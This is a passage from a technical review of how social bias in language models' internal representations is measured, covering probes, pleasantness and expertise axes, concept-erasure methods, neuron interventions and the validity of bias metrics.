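Researchers can also reverse the design and place social groups on an axis unrelated to gender, such as valence, the psychological term for a word's pleasantness. The Implicit Association Test often measures attitudes by how readily people pair a group with pleasant words. *Evaluating Biased Attitude Associations of Language Models in an Intersectional Context* (Omrani Sabbaghi, Wolfe and Caliskan, 2023) builds a valence axis by training a linear support vector machine to separate 25 pleasant words, such as "love" and "rainbow", from 25 unpleasant ones, such as "murder" and "vomit".

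They then wrote phrases of the form "a young thin … female person". Each phrase has one word from each of 12 opposing pairs, such as "young" and "old", which gives 2¹² = 4,096 phrases. The researchers projected only the vector for "person", taken from the model's top layer. Because this word is the same in every phrase, any change in its projection must come from the words around it. The word also comes last, so its vector can reflect the whole phrase even in a model that processes text from left to right.

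For each pair, they calculated the same kind of effect size as Caliskan and colleagues, but from the positions of "person" instead of cosine similarities. In these examples, a positive number means that the first word made "person" more pleasant:

| Pair | ALBERT | GPT-Neo | RoBERTa | T5 | XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cisgender, transgender | 1.34 | 0.24 | 1.22 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| affluent, destitute | 0.67 | 1.10 | 0.12 | −0.03 | 0.52 |
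| heterosexual, homosexual | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.61 | 0.40 |
| white, black | 0.35 | −0.12 | 0.14 | 0.31 | −0.08 |
| young, old | −0.68 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.30 | −0.67 |
| male, female | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.93 | 0.01 |

All five models had less pleasant vectors for "person" after "transgender" and "homosexual" than after "cisgender" and "heterosexual". For race, age and sex, the models differed even in which group had the less pleasant vectors.

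This design lets researchers check the axis against human judgements. Omrani Sabbaghi and colleagues projected onto it 399 words that people had rated for pleasantness. In GPT-Neo's top layer, the correlation with the ratings was 0.81, compared with 0.56 for a measure based on cosine similarity. The axis also matched the ratings better than cosine similarity did in the top layers of the other four models, but in RoBERTa the correlation was only 0.48. RoBERTa's large effect for "transgender" is therefore less trustworthy than an equally large effect in GPT-Neo would be.

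"Destitute" describes an unpleasant situation, so a negative effect may reflect the word's meaning more than an attitude towards poor people. The words also appeared in a fixed order, which could affect how strongly each one influences "person".

Omrani Sabbaghi and colleagues partly addressed the question of order by testing GPT-Neo on 3,840 shorter phrases, with five attributes in every possible order. If an attribute had no effect, each of its two words would appear in about half of the most unpleasant tenth of the phrases. Instead, "homosexual" appeared in more than 99% of them and "transgender" in 93%. The result for "transgender" suggests a much stronger effect than the 0.24 from the longer phrases, so the strength of the association depended heavily on the template.

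### Axes and probes in newer models

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Self-Reflection Mechanisms of LLMs through Biased Attitude Associations*, applied the pleasantness axis to four open chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama-3, Llama-3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5). The correlation with human ratings was 0.75–0.87 when they used the last piece of split words and 0.37–0.71 when they used the first. This supports the common practice of using the last piece in models that read from left to right.

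They asked each model whether a phrase such as "A white … person" fits common expectations, and then told it to review its understanding for stereotypes. They measured the position of "person" before and after this instruction. Across the 12 pairs of attributes, the variance of the positions fell by 73–88% on average, depending on the model. It also fell by 55–82% with an instruction that gave no such guidance, so the warning about stereotypes may not explain much of the change.

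The results for individual groups were less encouraging. The effect size between opposing groups shrank in only 53–70% of cases, and Zhang and colleagues warn that reflection can amplify some biases. But an effect size is the gap between two groups divided by the standard deviation, so it can grow even when the gap shrinks. Suppose the gap is 1.0 and the standard deviation is 2.0, which gives an effect size of 0.5. If the variance falls by 84%, the standard deviation falls to 0.8. If the gap also halves to 0.5, the effect size rises to 0.625. Researchers should therefore report the gap as well as the effect size.

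Some of the amplification may still be real, because Llama-3's answers also changed unequally. Among phrases that the model first labeled contrary to expectations, reflection changed the answer to "cannot be evaluated" for 86.5% of those with "heterosexual" but only 48.1% of those with "homosexual".

The axis can also represent a more specific judgement than pleasantness. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) built an axis of expertise for two Gemma-2 models and Llama-3-8B. They built it without training a classifier, by subtracting the average vector for statements by novices, such as "I'm just starting to learn about this topic", from the average for statements by experts. They then added a description of the user, such as "For reference, I'm a woman", to work-related questions and measured the last token's position on the axis.

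As a check, they compared users with relevant and irrelevant occupations, and those with a relevant one scored higher in nearly all professions. Scores also differed between social groups, but not always in line with stereotypes. The smaller Gemma model's vectors indicated more expertise for White and Black users than for Hispanic and Asian users, while the larger one's indicated high expertise for low-income, Hispanic and Black users. The reading level of the answers hardly varied with race or gender, so a user's position on the axis could differ without a visible difference in the text.

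The recent work closest to Bommasani and Liang's probe is *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025), which trained linear probes on chat models to predict a user's age, gender, race or socioeconomic status directly. Each probe had a label for every group and another for "no information", much like the "none" label for nurses. The probes were trained on users' introductions, including 882 for gender and 1,082 for race.

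Counting such a probe's predictions over many conversations would give a group score for users instead of words. However, the researchers followed each introduction with the unfinished sentence "I think the [attribute] of this user is". This makes the user's group relevant to the next word, so the probe may detect information that would be harder to extract during an ordinary conversation.

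## Does the model use what the probe finds, and does the score predict behaviour?

A probe can recover a nurse's gender from a vector even if the model never uses that information. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) explains that this can happen because researchers first train the model on its own task and then train the probe on the resulting vectors. The probe's accuracy therefore describes the vectors but not how the rest of the model uses them.

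Whether a model uses information also depends on the task. A language model may use the gender in its vector for "nurse" to choose between "she" and "he" later in the passage, but that wouldn't show that it uses the same information to judge the nurse's competence.

### Properties that a model doesn't need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether networks encode a property that can't help with their task. They trained small networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Ordinary training data mixes past and present tense, so tense might help with the answer. For comparison, they built a control dataset of 69,652 sentence pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense. Since tense never varied in this dataset, learning it couldn't help the networks choose the right answer.

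They then trained probes to predict the tense of new sentences from each network's vectors. Guessing would be right 50% of the time:

| Network | Probe accuracy, mixed tenses in training (%) | Probe accuracy, past tense only (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of word vectors | 82.4 | 82.2 |
| LSTM, average over words | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| LSTM, maximum over words | 81.1 | 81.0 |
| LSTM, last word | 80.4 | 78.4 |

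Much of this information came from the GloVe vectors that the networks started with. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, the accuracy of the tense probes fell from 75–84% to 60–63%. Even then, the probes were almost equally accurate whether or not tense could have helped with the task.

They also ran an artificial test in which a network had to decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. They inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings, where it was irrelevant. A probe could still tell which strings contained a "c" far more often than chance. It was less accurate for networks with fewer hidden units, so spare capacity may be one reason networks keep information they don't need.

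Other evidence suggests that some measures of extractability better indicate whether a model uses a property. Belinkov cites Lovering and colleagues (2021), who measured extractability by description length and found that the more easily a probe could extract a property, the more the model's predictions agreed with that property. This is still a correlation, so to find out whether the model depends on a property, researchers have to change the vectors.

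### Removing the information

The basic operation is to remove the direction that a linear probe uses. If w is the probe's list of weights and x is a vector, the new vector is

x′ = x − ((w · x) / |w|²) w

In the two-number example from earlier, the gender axis is w = (−1, 1) and "nurse" is (3, 4). Then w · x is 1 and |w|² is 2, so x′ = (3, 4) − 0.5 × (−1, 1) = (3.5, 3.5). The new vector is halfway between the women's side and the men's side.

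Removing one direction is seldom enough, because the same information usually exists in others too. Gonen and Goldberg's classifier, for example, still recovered most words' original gender lean after debiasing. Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) therefore proposed iterative nullspace projection, which repeats the operation:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the group.
2. Remove the direction or directions that it uses from every vector.
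3. Train a new probe on the changed vectors.
4. Repeat until a new probe does no better than always predicting the most common label.

The name comes from linear algebra, where a probe's nullspace is the set of vectors for which its weighted sums are all zero.

Elazar and colleagues (2021) used this procedure to test whether a language model uses a property, in a method called amnesic probing. They removed a property such as part of speech from the model's vectors, passed the changed vectors through the rest of the model, and measured how much worse it became at predicting words. Belinkov reports their main finding that removing a property did not necessarily cause a large drop in performance, even when a probe could extract that property with high accuracy.

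Giulianelli and colleagues (2018) used a different intervention and found evidence that the model does use what the probe finds. Their probe predicted whether a subject was singular or plural, and they used it to push the model's vectors towards the right answer. This had little effect on word prediction in general but improved it on sentences designed to test subject-verb agreement. The two results are compatible, since a model can use some of the properties that probes find and not others.

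A researcher could hide the pronoun in "The nurse finished her shift", remove gender from BERT's vector for "nurse", and see how the probabilities of "her" and "his" change. If the procedure takes 50 rounds, it removes 50 of BERT's 768 dimensions. Losing any 50 might affect the predictions, so the test needs a comparison that removes 50 random directions instead. If the probabilities don't change, the result is also hard to interpret, because the vectors for other words in the sentence may contain the same information.

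A newer method needs no repetition. LEACE, short for "least-squares concept erasure", which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the fact that no linear probe can beat a constant prediction if every group has the same average vector. It calculates the smallest change, in average squared distance, that makes the averages equal. For two groups the formula is

x′ = x − c d, where c = (d · Σ⁻¹(x − μ)) / (d · Σ⁻¹d)

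Here d is the difference between the two groups' average vectors, μ is the overall average, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the vectors' entries vary together. c measures how far x lies towards one group, allowing for correlations between entries. Subtracting c times d from each x moves the two groups' averages to the same point.

LEACE guarantees that linear probes will fail on the data used to calculate it, but a nonlinear probe may still succeed. Suppose half of women's vectors are at −2 on some axis and half are at 2, while men's are all at 0. Both averages are 0, so LEACE changes nothing, but the rule "predict 'women' if the value is far from 0" is always right. The later layers of a language model are also nonlinear and could use such a rule.

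### When removal takes out the wrong thing

Removal tests also assume that a probe's direction represents the property in its labels. Kumar, Tan and Sharma dispute this in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022). They prove that a probe trained to keep its boundary as far as possible from the data will often use other features that correlate with the property. This can happen even when the property's own features would be enough for perfect accuracy.

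For example, suppose a vector has two entries, one for gender (1 for women, −1 for men) and one for setting (1 for a hospital, −1 for elsewhere). In the labelled contexts, all the female nurses work in hospitals and all the male nurses work elsewhere, so the vectors are (1, 1) and (−1, −1). A probe that used only the gender entry would classify them perfectly, with each vector at a distance of 1 from the boundary. A probe that used both entries equally would put each vector at a distance of 1.41, so training would produce that probe instead.

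Removing this probe's direction turns both vectors into (0, 0). A second probe finds nothing, so the researchers conclude that they have erased gender. But a woman nurse on a home visit has the vector (1, −1) and a man in a hospital has (−1, 1), and the removal leaves both unchanged, so these vectors still encode gender. The model has also lost information about the setting in the original contexts and may become worse at predicting words such as "ward". The researchers would wrongly attribute this to the loss of gender.

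The toy projection of "nurse" has a similar flaw. Removing the gender axis moves "carpenter" from (4, 3) to (3.5, 3.5), where it also puts "nurse", so everything that distinguished the two professions is lost.

Balanced contexts reduce the problem. If women and men appear equally often in both settings, the second entry no longer helps, and the probe learns to use only the first. Matched sentences that differ only in "she" and "he" balance everything else in the sentence. A natural corpus may not be balanced, and researchers can only balance the features they think of.

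### Flipping neurons for race and ethnicity

Three studies from 2026 apply these ideas to social groups in openly available models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (Hu, Li and Gao, 2026) combined probes with an intervention on single neurons. In the models it studied, each neuron adds a fixed vector to a word's representation, scaled by the neuron's activity, so changing that activity changes how much of the vector the neuron adds.

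One dataset contains sentences from hospital notes. Some mention a patient's race directly, while others give only an indirect cue, such as the need for a Spanish interpreter. Linear probes with three labels (White, Black or African American, and Asian) correctly classified 90–94% of the direct mentions and 76–82% of the indirect ones.

To find out what the probes had learned, Hu and colleagues looked up the words in the model's vocabulary that best matched each probe's direction. For indirect mentions, the direction for "White" matched words such as "Russia" and "Moscow", because Russian was the most common language recorded for White patients in the notes. This is a real case of the problem with correlated features, since a removal test based on that direction would delete information about Russia and might leave most other information about White patients in place.

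They then searched the last four layers for neurons whose fixed vectors pointed in the same direction as the probe, and kept those that clearly matched words for the group. To test their influence, they asked each model to choose a patient's race from a note with only an indirect cue. Llama-3.1-8B classified 395 of 537 White patients as Asian. For notes that the models had got wrong, the researchers reversed the effect of the neurons linked to the wrong answer and made it five times as strong:

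| Model | Most common error | Number of errors of this kind | Correct after the intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | White patient classified as Asian | 27 | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | White patient classified as Black | 16 | 75% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | White patient classified as Asian | 395 | about 80% |

These figures are for neurons found with direct mentions, and neurons found with indirect mentions had less effect. Stronger interventions damaged the answers. When the researchers increased the factor from 5 to 20, Qwen gave no valid answer in 63% of cases.

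The intervention shows that these neurons can affect an answer, but it is weaker evidence of bias. The researchers chose the neurons partly because they make words like "Asian" more likely, so suppressing them should make that answer rarer. This corrects the errors in the table but might also make the model misclassify patients who are Asian, and the reported success rates don't cover those patients. The prompt also asked for the patient's race, so the model was supposed to use racial cues. A stronger test of bias would use a decision where race is irrelevant and compare the effect of suppressing these neurons with that of suppressing an equal number of random ones.

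More active neurons do not always have more influence on a model's answers. In Llama, the "Asian" neurons from indirect mentions were more active than those from direct mentions, yet intervening on them changed fewer answers. Hu and colleagues suggest that other parts of the network compensated. They also argue that information about race in a model is not a problem in itself, and that bias arises when the model applies it where it shouldn't.

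### Gender bias during step-by-step reasoning

In *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning*, Pearman, Osborne and colleagues (2026) tested whether telling a model to think step by step makes it less biased. They used four sets of questions, including BBQ. Each question had a stereotypical answer, an anti-stereotypical answer and a version of "unknown", which was always correct. Step-by-step reasoning helped some models on some questions. For example, Llama-3-8B chose "unknown" for 43% of the ambiguous BBQ questions without reasoning and 76% with it.

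To see whether the vectors had changed as well, Pearman and colleagues trained small neural networks as probes on the models Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ. The probes predicted which kind of answer the model had chosen, and their accuracy was mostly high both with and without reasoning. The researchers conclude that reasoning corrects bias only superficially, because gender bias is still present in the vectors.

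The probes don't support such a strong conclusion. They read the vector for the answer after the model had chosen it. A model that has just picked the stereotypical option probably represents that choice, whatever led to it. A probe would probably succeed in the same way on questions about geography. The researchers changed nothing inside the models, so they couldn't test whether information about gender had caused the answers. They also warn that leakage between training and test data may have inflated the results.

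The effect of reasoning on the probes varied too. With reasoning, probe accuracy fell from 100% to 85% in layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B on one set of questions, but rose from 51% to 93% in layer 10 of Qwen2.5-32B on another. Each of these tests had only about 40 questions. On BBQ, the larger Qwen model chose "unknown" so often that a probe could be right 99.8% of the time without recognising any biased answers, and the researchers excluded those results.

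The paper's conflicting figures for Qwen also make it hard to compare the probes with the models' behaviour. With step-by-step reasoning, the smaller Qwen model answers "unknown" to 97% of ambiguous BBQ questions in one table and 55% in another.

### Estimates of a user's expertise

The study by Fuentes and Mueller comes closest to testing every step from group to vector to output. A user's position on the study's expertise axis varied with race and gender, but the reading level of the models' answers hardly did. Reading level combines sentence length, word length and the share of uncommon words. For each group, the researchers averaged it over 10,000 answers to questions from 20 professions.

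To test whether the axis affects behaviour, they added a multiple of it to the vectors in a middle layer. Pushing towards "expert" raised the reading level of the answers, and pushing towards "novice" lowered it. They repeated the test with a hiring task, in which the models read 111 CVs for an IT job and answered "yes" or "no". The table shows the percentage of candidates hired:

| Model | Pushed towards "novice" | No change | Pushed towards "expert" |
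|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 24.8 | 49.6 | 74.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.7 | 78.4 | 78.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.2 | 95.3 | 98.9 |

Moving vectors along the axis can therefore change decisions. Fuentes and Mueller infer that behavioural tests underestimate bias, because even when the outputs look the same, the groups differ along an axis that affects behaviour.

That inference leaves out the size of the differences. If the effect is roughly proportional, then

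effect on output = difference between groups on the axis × change in output per unit of movement

Suppose a push of 20 units raises the hiring rate by 25 percentage points, or 1.25 points per unit. A difference of 0.2 units between women and men would then change the rate by only 0.25 points. A change that small would rarely affect a decision, and no test with 111 CVs could detect it. Researchers should report how large the push was compared with the natural difference between groups, so readers can make this calculation.

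The hiring results also don't clearly support the main text's claim that the internal signals behind hiring decisions differ between groups when hiring rates do not. In the appendix, neither the hiring rates nor the internal expertise scores differed significantly by race or gender. In Gemma-2-9B, the average expertise scores for the four combinations of race and gender were between 67.0 and 67.3. The hiring rates were also imprecise, with margins of error of about ±9 points for each group in Gemma-2-2B.

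Income was the only irrelevant attribute that affected the answers. All three models tended to give simpler answers to users who described themselves as low-income. In Gemma-2-9B, however, these users had high expertise scores, so perceived expertise can't explain its simpler answers. Similarly, the candidates that Llama-3-8B rejected often had higher expertise scores than those it accepted, even though pushing along the axis changed its decisions. An axis may therefore not explain a model's normal choices, even if pushing along it changes the output.

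### Do internal scores predict bias in tasks?

Another approach is to compare many models and check whether those with more internal bias also behave in a more biased way. Researchers call measures of vectors or word probabilities intrinsic, and measures of performance on a task extrinsic. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (Goldfarb-Tarrant et al., 2021) compared hundreds of models built on static embeddings, using two tasks in English and Spanish: detecting hate speech and working out whom a pronoun refers to. Scores on the cosine-based association test did not correlate reliably with biased behaviour across tasks and languages.

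Their result could mean that internal associations don't matter or that the cosine test measures them badly. Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues (2023) examined both possibilities with contextual models in *How Far Can It Go?*. They trained a linear probe to distinguish female words such as "mother" from male words such as "father", then applied it to words with a gender stereotype, such as "nurse" and "carpenter". They took the stereotyped words from sentences without gendered words, so the probe couldn't rely on explicit gender cues in the sentence.

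A probe's accuracy is the share of its predictions that match the stereotype, which should be 50% if there is no association. Its confidence is the average distance of its probabilities from 0.5. If a probe gives "nurse" a 51% probability of being female and "carpenter" a 51% probability of being male, its accuracy is 100% but its confidence is only 0.01.

Tokpo and colleagues compared BERT-large with three versions treated to reduce gender bias. Context-debias retrains the model so that stereotyped words are at right angles to gendered ones. Sent-debias removes gender directions from the finished vectors. The third method trains the model on text with swapped gender words. They then fine-tuned each version, which means training it further for a specific task, to predict people's professions from online biographies:

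| Version of BERT | Cosine effect size | Probe accuracy (%) | Probe confidence | Gender gap in task (points) | Effect of swapping gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.68 | 78 | 0.20 | 13.5 | 0.051 |
| Context-debias | 0.26 | 62 | 0.16 | 14.0 | 0.051 |
| Sent-debias | 1.68 | 76 | 0.02 | 13.2 | 0.007 |
| Gender-swapped text | 1.15 | 75 | 0.16 | 13.2 | 0.047 |

The gender gap is the difference between how often the system correctly classifies women and men in the same profession. The last column shows how much the predicted probability changes on average when the researchers swap the gendered words in a biography.

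Context-debias removed most of the bias by the cosine test, but the gender gap did not shrink. Measured bias even rose, from 1.30 to 1.65, on the word-probability test by Kurita and colleagues. The probe was a better check on the treatments, because its accuracy stayed well above 50% in every version, but it didn't predict the gender gap either. All four gaps lie within one percentage point of one another, and each has a margin of error of two or three points, so there was almost no variation to predict.

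Sent-debias greatly reduced the effect of swapping gender and had by far the lowest probe confidence. But the method removes gender from the vector for the whole text just before the final classifier, which would reduce the effect of gendered words directly, so this result is only weak evidence that confidence predicts behaviour better than accuracy does. On a second task, detecting toxic comments, the same method reduced the effect of swapping gender from 0.116 to 0.069, while the gap between women and men grew from 4.4 to 7.4 points. Because these two measures of behaviour moved in opposite directions, no internal score could have predicted both.

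Changing the training data for the task generally had a larger effect than changing the model beforehand. When Tokpo and colleagues added gender-swapped copies of the biographies, the effect of swapping gender in the original BERT fell from 0.051 to 0.008. The gender gap fell only from 13.5 to 12.2 points, which is within the margin of error.

Steed and colleagues (2022) likewise found that bias in RoBERTa before fine-tuning contributed little to bias afterwards. According to Tokpo and colleagues, part of that study used a word-probability measure that doesn't work properly with Sent-debias, so the study's evidence about Sent-debias is weaker.

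Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) found a closer connection between internal scores and behaviour. They reduced biased behaviour during fine-tuning and then measured how the vectors had changed. The description length of gender indicated this change better than a contextual version of the cosine test, and it revealed cases where the debiasing was superficial. The results may differ partly because Orgad and colleagues measured vectors and behaviour in the same fine-tuned model, while Tokpo and colleagues measured the vectors before a further round of training that could change them. An internal score is more likely to predict behaviour if researchers calculate it for the model that people will use.

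Researchers can measure a chat model's vectors and answers without fine-tuning it for each task. The study of expertise did this, and its internal scores still did not match the reading level of the answers for race, gender and, in one model, income. But it compared only three models and used one main measure of the answers, which is too little data to estimate a correlation.

None of these studies tested the score that Bommasani and Liang calculate by counting a probe's predicted groups. The existing evidence concerns cosine tests, extractability and positions on an axis, so it is still unknown whether a higher count-based score predicts more biased behaviour.

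### Dormant risk or harmless information?

A probe may find an association that doesn't appear in the model's output. This could be a dormant risk that becomes visible when someone fine-tunes the model or uses it in a new setting. Bommasani and Liang described GPT-2's associations this way when most of the apparent amplification did not reach its generated text. Or it could be information that the model stores but doesn't use, like the letter "c" in the artificial strings.

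Fuentes and Mueller favour the first interpretation. They note that fine-tuning, and prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, can bring back behaviour that earlier training had suppressed. They suggest that hidden social biases could reappear in the same way, but they did not test this. Their comparison of models before and after instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, gives their view a little support. The tuning left the order of groups on the expertise axis mostly unchanged, and a consistent gap in reading level by income appeared only afterwards. However, the gap could have come from the tuning examples rather than from an association the model already had.

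Karvonen and Marks (2025), who designed the original version of the hiring task, provide better evidence that a model can have a hidden bias. The models they tested could treat candidates equally in simple tests but favour some groups once the prompt included realistic details about the employer. Neutralising the directions for race and gender inside the models removed most of the difference, so the models had been using that information in their decisions. But the bias favoured Black and female candidates. A stereotype measured in the vectors would have predicted the opposite, so the information did not show which group would benefit.

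The fine-tuning experiments are evidence against a general version of the dormant-risk view. After training on the same biographies, the treated versions of BERT had almost the same gender gaps as the original. They should have been less biased if latent stereotypes strongly affected what a model learns next. Another possible explanation is that the biographies contain words like "she", so even a model without stereotypes could have learned from them to link gender with professions. But when Tokpo and colleagues deleted gendered words and names, the gap was 12.5 points for the original BERT and 11.7 for the Context-debias version, a difference well within the margin of error.

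This test would be stronger if the treatments had worked better. The probe's accuracy on stereotyped words was still 62–82% in the treated versions of BERT and ALBERT, a related model, so the researchers had no model without the association to compare against. The tasks also had plenty of training data. A latent association could matter more when a developer has only a few hundred examples, because the model then depends more on what it already represents, or when the developer leaves the model unchanged and trains only a simple classifier on its vectors. Ravichander and colleagues accept that probes are useful for showing what information is available to such a classifier.

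To decide between the two interpretations, researchers could make two copies of a model, erase the gender association in one, and check with new linear and nonlinear probes that it is gone. A third copy, with an equal number of random directions removed, would show how much damage the erasure does by itself. They could then fine-tune all three on the same examples, increasing the number from a hundred to many thousands, and measure bias in the task at each size. If the association is a dormant risk, the intact copy should become biased after fewer examples than the erased one. If all three copies become biased at the same rate, the association made no difference to that task.

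## Is the score a valid measure of bias?

Nobody can observe bias directly, so we can't check a probe's score against a true value. Social scientists have the same problem with intelligence and political ideology. They deal with it through measurement modelling, a set of methods for designing and testing measures of things they can't observe. Bommasani and Liang use these methods to argue that people can trust the probe and their other four measures.

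### Constructs and measurements

In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) proposed using measurement modelling to study fairness in computer systems. They call the thing to be measured a construct, and the procedure that turns observations into a number its operationalisation. Socioeconomic status, for example, is a construct that can be operationalised as income. This assumes that income reflects status well, which is wrong for a wealthy artist who earns little. For a probe, the construct is the bias in a model's associations, and the operationalisation includes the labelling rules, the classifier, the count and the reference distribution.

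A system can predict accurately and still measure the wrong thing. Jacobs and Wallach describe models that US healthcare providers use to choose patients for extra care. Many of these models use a patient's predicted future costs as a measure of the patient's needs. But Black patients had less access to care, so their care had cost less than that of White patients with comparable needs. Only 18% of the patients one model selected were Black. Similarly, a probe can predict human labels well even if the number of "women" predictions is a poor measure of bias.

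A measure is valid if it captures the construct, and reliable if similar inputs give similar results. *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (2022) explains that failures of validity and reliability call for different responses. If a measure is only unreliable, the theory behind it may be sound and researchers may just need a better implementation. For example, a probe's score that changes with every new set of 100 labelled contexts might become stable with 1,000. But more labels won't help if the score rises because the vectors contain less gender information, as in the earlier example with an ideal probe.

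### Which tests included the probe?

Bommasani and Liang tested their measures against eight criteria, six for validity and two for reliability. Different criteria involved different measures, so much of the evidence doesn't concern the probe:

| Criterion | What Bommasani and Liang examined | Was the probe included? |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity: the results look plausible | Gender scores for eight professions | Yes, with BERT |
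| Content validity: the measure fits the definition of bias | The structure of DivDist | Only as part of the framework |
| Convergent validity: the measure agrees with credible measures of the same thing | Human labels and word lists, both applied to text | No |
| Predictive validity: the measure predicts related things | Static embeddings and US labour statistics | No |
| Hypothesis validity: the measure is useful for research | Amplification in GPT-2, and "debiased" static embeddings | Yes, with GPT-2 |
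| Consequential validity: using the measure does good | Adoption by a benchmark | No |
| Agreement between annotators | Labels for 40 contexts | Only the kind of label it learns from |
| Sensitivity: the scores survive small changes to the method | Word lists, normalisation and distance | Partly |

The face validity test was easy to pass. Only the score for "librarian" went against the US stereotype, and Bommasani and Liang had an explanation for it. A lean towards women would have matched the stereotype, so either result would have seemed plausible. Jacobs and Wallach consider face validity necessary but subjective, and want other evidence alongside it.

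Bommasani and Liang argue that DivDist has content validity because its steps match their definition of bias. This is a good argument about structure, but Jacobs and Wallach also require a measure to include only properties related to the construct. The probe's count doesn't meet this requirement because it also depends on how common each label was in training and how clearly the vectors indicate gender.

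Bommasani and Liang considered no earlier measure credible enough for a test of convergent validity, so they compared their two measures for text with each other. Their published scores for the eight professions allow a rough test of the probe. The probe's scores have a rank correlation of 0.90 with those from word lists, 0.75 with those from human labels, and 0.67 with those from averaged BERT vectors. Eight professions are too few to be confident about this order. Still, the probe and the averaged vectors both measure BERT's vectors, so they should agree with each other better than either agrees with a measure of the text. Instead, the probe agrees best with the word lists. Jacobs and Wallach also warn that agreement with a poorly validated measure can create a false sense of security.

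The evidence for predictive validity comes entirely from word2vec. Bommasani and Liang compared gender and racial bias in the vectors for 104 professions with labour statistics, both across the decades of the twentieth century and across professions in 2010. These are the rank correlations for their static-embedding measure and three older ones:

| Measure | Gender, by decade | Gender, 2010 | Race, by decade | Race, 2010 |
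|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bommasani and Liang | 0.83 | 0.42 | 0.842 | 0.369 |
| Garg and colleagues, cosine version | 0.758 | 0.633 | – | – |
| Caliskan and colleagues | 0.709 | 0.505 | – | – |
| Manzini and colleagues | −0.648 | 0.193 | −0.903 | −0.396 |

The comparison by decade has only about ten data points, and any two quantities that change steadily over a century will be strongly correlated. In the more demanding 2010 comparison, Garg and colleagues' measure and Caliskan and colleagues' measure both did better on gender than the new measure. The new measure's main advantage is that it also works for race.

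Testing the probe in the same way would be expensive, because it would need 31,200 labelled contexts (300 for each of 104 professions). The test would also be questionable, because a probe applied to Wikipedia should describe the librarians in Wikipedia, even if they differ from those in the workforce. Predicting the model's behaviour would be a better test, but none of the studies discussed in the previous section tested a count-based score this way.

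For hypothesis validity, Bommasani and Liang used the probe to test whether GPT-2 amplifies bias. This shows that researchers can apply the probe to an interesting question, but not that the answer is right, especially since the comparison switched from word lists to the probe. A second experiment used eight combinations of static embedding, debiasing method and type of group. Each method reduced bias on the metric it was designed to reduce. On Bommasani and Liang's metric, bias fell in one case, stayed the same to three decimal places in another and rose in six. This is a good reason not to judge a debiasing method by its own metric, but the experiment again did not use the probe.

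The sensitivity test was narrow. Word lists don't apply to the probe, and changing from L1 to L2 can't affect the ranking with two groups, so the only informative change was the switch to softmax. It gave a rank correlation of 0.79 and an R² of 0.71, the lowest values for any of the measures. Bommasani and Liang also report no tests with different labelled contexts, layers, regularisation strengths or random seeds, which is a more serious concern because softmax is a poor fit for counts anyway.

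### Two missing tests

Jacobs and Wallach list seven aspects of validity. Bommasani and Liang cover six of them, leaving out discriminant validity, which concerns whether a measure picks up other constructs by mistake. Bommasani and Liang also omit test–retest reliability, which means that repeated measurements agree if the construct hasn't changed. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of a New York teacher who scored 6 out of 100 for effectiveness one year and 96 the next. An unreliable measure is a far more likely explanation than such a large change in his teaching.

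These omissions were avoidable. *Gender Stereotype Reinforcement* (2020), which proposed a measure of gender stereotypes in search rankings, had already used Jacobs and Wallach's framework and discussed discriminant validity.

Researchers could test a probe's discriminant validity by adding increasing amounts of random noise to all the vectors, then retraining the probe and recalculating the score at each step. The noise makes gender harder to extract but doesn't favour women or men. If "carpenter" appears more biased as the noise increases, the score partly measures how easily the probe can extract gender.

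One way to test reliability would be to divide the labelled articles into two random halves, train a probe on each half and apply both probes to the same new contexts. A high correlation between the two sets of scores would show that the ranking of professions doesn't depend on which articles people labelled, but the ranking could still be invalid because both probes could make the same mistake.

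If a language model labels the contexts, researchers have to validate its labels as well as the probe. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies the same framework to language models that judge other models' answers, and distinguishes random errors from systematic ones. More labels can reduce the effect of random errors, but not the effect of systematic ones, such as stereotypes that the probe can learn from the language model's labels.

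### Does the HELM benchmark use the probe?

Bommasani and Liang cite the use of their measures in HELM, a Stanford benchmark, as evidence of consequential validity. They report that HELM adopted the measures as its default bias metrics and used them to evaluate more than 30 language models. However, HELM adopted a text version of the measures, not the probe. This version compares the word counts described earlier with an equal split.

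*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, which introduced the benchmark, defines bias as "a systematic asymmetry in language choice". A model's vectors are not language choices, so the probe doesn't measure bias in that sense. A probe would also be impractical for many of the models, because it needs access to their vectors. *HELM Lite* (Liang, Mai and colleagues, 2023), a simplified version of the benchmark, dropped two other metrics because many newer models didn't even provide word probabilities.

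Later versions of HELM moved away from the counts. HELM Lite covers only capabilities. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) combines five benchmarks covering six kinds of risk, including discrimination. It measures social bias with *BBQ*, a question-answering test that a Stanford catalogue of benchmarks now marks as saturated, meaning that it no longer separates the best models well.

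According to HELM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, volunteers have maintained the project since June 1, 2026, and its leaderboards will receive no new evaluations, so they no longer provide a growing record of the text version's use. Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, the software's home page, still lists bias among its metrics, so people can still use that version.

Adoption is weak evidence of consequential validity. Jacobs and Wallach ask how using a measure changes the world and whether we want that change. Answering this for HELM would require finding out whether developers changed their models because of the bias scores, and whether anyone benefited.

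### When is an association a bias?

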